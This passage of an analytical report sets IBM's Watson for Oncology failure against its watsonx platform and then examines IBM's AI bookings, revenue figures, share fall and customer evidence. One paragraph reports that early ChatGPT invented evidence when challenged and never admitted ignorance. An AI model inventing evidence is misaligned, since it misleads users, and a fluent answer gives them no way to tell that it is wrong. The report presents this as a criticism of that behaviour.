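| Training relied on a few specialists and invented cases | Partly, since IBM lacked medical expertise | No, a customer could train a system the same way |
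| IBM sold the product without trials of whether patients did better | No | No |
| Users thought the advice reflected practice around the world | No | Partly, since customers who build a system know what went into it |

Krishna's account explains why the product was weak, but not why IBM sold it to dozens of hospitals or why some of their doctors misunderstood where its advice came from. The critics explain those facts better. The fault they identify is also more serious, because testing a weak product in a trial is a normal part of research. A trial would have given IBM a reason to improve the software or stop selling it.

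The two explanations are connected, however, by the time it takes to discover a mistake. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a customer service program complains the same day, but when a cancer adviser recommends the second-best treatment, the effect may take years to appear, and then only in a comparison of many patients. IBM had chosen a field in which a company could oversell its product for years before the results contradicted its claims. Krishna was therefore right that IBM should have started elsewhere, but the stakes were only part of the reason.

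This suggests that the precedent is less relevant when a bank uses watsonx to match controls to policies, because its auditors can check a few hundred matches in a week. If IBM has exaggerated what watsonx can do, the bank will soon know and will not have lost much. The precedent is much more relevant when a customer builds something whose errors are slow to appear, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan or which patients need a specialist. A modular design does not prevent customers from building such systems. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Fierce Network in 2023 that IBM's AI would be especially attractive in highly regulated industries, and named health care as one of them.

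A modular platform also changes who is responsible for showing that the product works. IBM trained and sold Watson for Oncology as a finished adviser, so IBM was responsible for testing it. With watsonx, the customer assembles the application, and IBM can reasonably say that the customer should test it. Some customers will do this well. The Danish hospital that decided against Watson for Oncology was protected by its own check, not by IBM's design.

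### Old technology and new

A simpler objection to the comparison is that Watson Health used technology that nobody would choose today. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, partly supports this. It describes the history of AI up to the early 2000s as mostly disappointing, because systems that did well on small test problems failed in practical use, and cites IBM's health care losses as a late example. Neural networks, by contrast, "exceeded expectations in one application after another" during the 2010s.

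That contrast is fair for some of Watson's failings. Language models read abbreviations and untidy notes far better than Watson did, and developers do not have to prepare them separately for each cancer, so Watson's difficulties with those tasks are very weak evidence about watsonx. But IBM was selling Watson for Oncology in the same years that neural networks were succeeding elsewhere, so the period alone cannot explain the failure. The column also lists hype as common to both eras, calling the older AI "hugely hyped" and the newer "spectacularly hyped".

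Language models also brought a problem that the quiz-playing Watson had handled rather well by staying silent when its confidence was low. The early ChatGPT, according to the column, never admitted ignorance and invented evidence when users challenged it. The column tested ChatGPT on six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant no longer gained by switching doors, and ChatGPT advised switching every time. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so these results are no guide to current products. But a fluent answer still looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, so users cannot judge a system by reading its output.

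Krishna told Masters of Scale that developers can instruct a model to admit uncertainty, have a second model check the first, and pass doubtful cases to a person. He guessed that human customer service agents are right 85 percent of the time and that a suitably constrained AI would "probably" be right 95 percent of the time. He gave no source for either number, and customers should measure both before relying on them. His advice to use AI where mistakes are easy to undo is sounder, and essentially repeats what he said in 2022.

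Other lessons from Watson Health apply whatever the technology. A hospital still has to fit new software into its records and routines and find out whether patients do better. *AI Chief*, a Newsweek report (Kayser, 2026), quotes Philip Payne, the chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine in St. Louis, on the "real danger" of ignoring decades of research on medical AI because the current systems seem new. Payne did not mention Watson. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), from the same month, a Google Cloud executive said that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity threatened to keep health care organisations from expanding their AI pilots. Google sells cloud services to those organisations and has an interest in offering to solve the problem, but MD Anderson had much the same experience with its cancer adviser.

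## What sales figures and customers show about watsonx

IBM does not report watsonx sales separately. The closest figure it has given is just over $1.5 billion of AI software revenue in the year to March 2026, about 2 percent of its total revenue. IBM sells far more AI consulting than AI software, and the largest changes in its 2026 results came from mainframes and acquisitions. There is much less evidence about what customers have gained from using watsonx.

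### What IBM counted

From the third quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, IBM reported what it called its generative AI book of business. According to the definition in IBM's annual report for 2025, this running total added up three different things:

- revenue from one-off software sales
- one year's value of each new contract for software that clients use online
- the full value of consulting contracts when clients sign them

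Suppose a bank buys one of each.

| Purchase | Added to the book | Revenue in the first year | Revenue over the whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting, $50 million over five years | $50 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Online subscription, $3 million a year for three years | $3 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Software licence, $2 million once | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

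These purchases add $55 million to the book of business but only $15 million to that year's revenue. IBM may never collect some of the remaining $40 million, because clients can cut back or cancel consulting work. The book of business also leaves out the later years of each subscription, so it understates software relative to consulting.

The total was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in the third quarter of 2023, IBM told investors in January 2026. It had grown to more than $9.5 billion by the third quarter of 2025 (IBM, 2025) and had passed $12.5 billion by the end of the year. The fourth quarter added about $3 billion, with record increases in both consulting and software. Consulting made up more than $10.5 billion of the final total, or about five-sixths, and software just over $2 billion.

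IBM's generative AI bookings total more than $12.5 billion, less than a tenth of the company's roughly $130 billion in revenue for 2024 and 2025, even without adding revenue from 2023. The comparison is rough because much of the consulting revenue from these bookings will arrive after 2025. CIO Dive reported that the bookings had surpassed $12.5 billion "last year", which makes more than two years of orders look like one year's.

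Nobody outside IBM can say what share of the book of business was watsonx. Software made up about one-sixth of the total, so watsonx software, as IBM counted it, could have been no more than that. It was probably less, because IBM also sells other AI software, such as Red Hat AI. Some of the consulting projects must have used watsonx too, but IBM also has partnerships with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and consulting work built on OpenAI's models would presumably have counted towards the total.

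### The figures that replaced it

IBM dropped the measure in January 2026. Kavanaugh, its chief financial officer, said AI was now "embedded across our business", so a separate figure no longer reflected AI's full value to the company. He had a point, because it is hard to say which projects are AI projects once consultants use AI on most of them. The measure was also flawed because a running total can only go up, even when business slows. IBM had just reported its best quarter on this measure, so it was not hiding a slowdown that had already happened. Still, it could have switched to quarterly AI revenue, which would have been more useful than the running total.

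The first reactions were mild. SiliconANGLE's *Strong revenue performance sends IBM stock soaring after-hours* (2026) mentioned the change and quoted an analyst who thought IBM had "some pep in their step again". On the next results call, in April, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether AI bookings had sped up or slowed down. Kavanaugh did not say, but he gave two new figures. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, wrote in *IBM Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show Software Growth and Mainframe AI Monetization* that IBM's AI messaging was facing "tougher investor scrutiny".

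The first new figure was revenue of more than $1.5 billion from AI platforms, agents, assistants and orchestration over the previous twelve months, according to a transcript from the site Stock Alarm. Kavanaugh said this revenue was growing by more than 40 percent a year. The category matches most of what IBM sells as watsonx, although it is unclear whether it includes watsonx.data. The $1.5 billion is about 5 percent of IBM's 2025 software revenue of roughly $30 billion.

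The second was more than $4 billion of annual recurring revenue, which normally means the yearly value of subscriptions and similar contracts in force. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, described this as the size of IBM's AI business. In the transcript, however, Kavanaugh gives the figure while talking about consulting. He said generative AI made up over 20 percent of consulting revenue, which was $5.3 billion that quarter. A fifth of that is about $1.1 billion, or a little over $4 billion a year, which suggests that the figure covers only consulting.

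If IBM's figures for AI software and consulting do not overlap, the two together brought in at least $5.5 billion a year, around 8 percent of its revenue. Millward noted that IBM did not update either figure in July. Krishna said then that watsonx was growing much faster than software as a whole, but software revenue had grown by only 5 percent and would not have grown at all without acquisitions.

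IBM did keep reporting how much of its consulting involved generative AI.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new consulting contracts | About 40% | About 50% | – |
| Share of the consulting backlog | About 30% | Over 30% | About 35% |
| Share of consulting revenue | Over 20% | – | About 30% |
| Growth in all consulting revenue, at constant exchange rates | 1% | 1% | 2% |

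AI's share of IBM's consulting revenue rose quickly, while consulting revenue as a whole barely grew. Between the first and third quarters, AI consulting revenue rose from about $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, and other consulting revenue fell by about the same amount. Either clients moved money from older kinds of project to AI, or IBM began to count more of its ordinary work as AI. Either way, AI has so far replaced existing consulting revenue more than it has added to it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back* that the unit's gross margin also narrowed, from 28.9 to 27.4 percent.

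### The July share fall and the third quarter

IBM's shares fell 25 percent on 14 July 2026, after it announced weak preliminary results for the second quarter. IBM's explanation had little to do with its AI products, though the headline of Insider Monkey's *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM) Survived One AI Scare in February* presented the fall as a possible second AI scare.

Krishna and Kavanaugh gave that explanation on the 22 July earnings call (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). They said many clients rushed to buy servers, storage and memory in the last weeks of June, before prices rose, and put off other large purchases to pay for them. Dozens of big deals did not close on time. Most were licence agreements for mainframes (the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions) and the software that runs on them. Clients usually pay for watsonx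 by subscription or by use, and Kavanaugh said that kind of spending was largely unaffected.

The AI boom may still have hurt IBM indirectly. Amit Daryanani, an analyst at Evercore ISI, suggested on the call that clients had moved money to AI infrastructure, and asked whether IBM's lost sales were "deferred or destroyed". Krishna replied that about a third of the delayed deals had already closed in three weeks. He said he would normally expect two-thirds to three-quarters to close within six months.

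The third-quarter results supported him. IBM (2026) reported revenue of $17.1 billion, up 6 percent at constant exchange rates, compared with growth of 1 percent the quarter before. Sales of mainframe software recovered, as expected if clients had only postponed their purchases. The table gives growth on the same basis for the businesses that moved most or matter most to watsonx.

| Business | Second quarter | Third quarter | Main cause |
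|---|---|---|---|
| Data software, including watsonx | +18% | +20% | The purchase of Confluent |
| Transaction processing (mainframe software) | −9% | +10% | Timing of large deals |
| Mainframes | −42% | −19% | Comparison with strong sales of a new model in 2025 |
| Other servers and storage | +37% | +32% | Demand linked to AI, and buying ahead of price rises |

Data software looks like the best sign of demand for IBM's AI, but much of its growth in 2026 seems to come from an acquisition. SiliconANGLE's *IBM blows past estimates, but declines to raise full-year forecast* (2026) quotes Duncan Van Kouteren of Nucleus Research as saying in April that the growth "seems like AI pull-through". In March IBM had completed its purchase of the data company Confluent, which accounts for most of the $11.4 billion that IBM spent on acquisitions in the first nine months of the year. Kavanaugh expected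 Confluent to add a little over 15 percentage points to the growth of data software in 2026. Because IBM will have owned Confluent for only about nine months of the year, that means roughly 20 points in each full quarter, which would account for all of the growth in the third.

Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley made a similar calculation in July and estimated that data revenue without Confluent had shrunk by a mid-single-digit percentage. Krishna did not dispute the estimate, but said that clients often buy data software as part of the large deals they had postponed. Watsonx could have grown strongly while IBM's older databases declined, but it is still too small to make up for their decline.

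In his statement on the third-quarter results, Krishna said clients were "now deploying Super Intelligence in ways that transform entire operating models". The term usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but here it meant AI. In September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the change as an attempt by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image.

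The order covers federal agencies, so IBM adopted the phrase by choice. Buyers cannot tell from it whether the products have improved. In his statement on the same quarter's results a year earlier, Krishna had announced a figure, the $9.5 billion book of business.

### Buyers, customers and one partner

SiliconANGLE's *IBM turns the corner with Watson* (2023) reported that watsonx.ai ranked third among generative AI platforms in an August 2023 survey of technology buyers by the research firm ETR, clearly behind Microsoft and OpenAI. At the time, watsonx.ai had been on sale for about a month, and Amazon had not yet generally released its competing service.

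ETR also scores products by subtracting the percentage of customers spending less on a product from the percentage spending more. Watson's score was negative in April 2023, just before the watsonx launch. By October it was 15.8 percent, compared with 67 percent for Microsoft and 78 percent for OpenAI. The share of customers new to Watson rose from 3.6 percent in July 2022 to 13 percent, and the share leaving fell from 16 to 7 percent.

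This is fairly good evidence that the launch revived interest in a declining product line. The figures include the older Watson products, so watsonx itself may have done better than the score suggests. But ChatGPT had made companies keen to try generative AI from almost any supplier, and some of the new customers were probably only experimenting. The surveys are also three years old, so they provide little evidence of how watsonx compares with its competitors in late 2026.

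Customers' results would be better evidence. When IBM (2026) presented its first-quarter results in April, it named several clients:

- ServiceNow uses watsonx to check data quality and to generate code.
- Nestlé tried watsonx.data in its order and payment operations, in what IBM called a proof of concept.
- The banks NatWest and RBC are modernising their mainframe systems with tools that include watsonx Code Assistant for Z.

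IBM gave no measured result for any of them. It said that financial companies were saving "tens of millions of dollars" by detecting fraud in real time, but it did not name the companies and credited the savings to an AI chip for mainframes, not watsonx.

IBM also said that clients using watsonx Code Assistant for Z were expanding their mainframe capacity three times as fast as other clients. The assistant may not have caused any of this growth, because a bank that plans to expand its mainframes has more reason to buy a tool for maintaining mainframe code. The extra capacity benefits IBM, which sells it, but the figure doesn't show whether customers' programmers finished their work sooner or made fewer mistakes.

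The most detailed results come from IBM's use of its own products. In January it said that more than 20,000 employees were using Bob, its AI coding tool, and reported average productivity gains of 45 percent. By April all of its developers were using Bob, and the average was the same. If these are the developers' own estimates, as the January wording suggests, they are weaker evidence than a comparison of finished work with and without the tool. Bob also uses models from Anthropic and Mistral as well as IBM's Granite, so the gain is not evidence for Granite in particular. SiliconANGLE reported in January that IBM had replaced 200 human resources roles with AI agents. This is relevant to Krishna's 2023 prediction that AI could take over 30 to 50 percent of repetitive office work, but the percentage replaced is unclear without the number of roles IBM started with.

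Phil Godwin, president of Clear Technologies, a Dallas IBM partner that sells IBM products, told Kovar in October 2026, "We're not doing much with watsonx." He said his company was "still very infrastructure-centric" and mostly sold servers, storage and automation software. But he also said it was having "quite a bit of success" with Bob among customers who run older business applications on IBM's Power servers.

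IBM counts Bob as part of watsonx, so Godwin was selling a watsonx product without thinking of it as one. This suggests the brand does not mean much even to some of the people who sell it. His remark is very weak evidence about demand, because a reseller that specialises in hardware would probably sell little of any AI platform. IBM also deals directly with its largest clients, the banks and other big companies most likely to buy all of watsonx. Partners' experience will matter more among smaller customers. Krishna told Millward he wanted partners to lead sales to about 100,000 of them, which he put at 30 percent of IBM's opportunity. A survey of a few hundred partners on what they had sold and whether customers had renewed would be far more informative than one interview.
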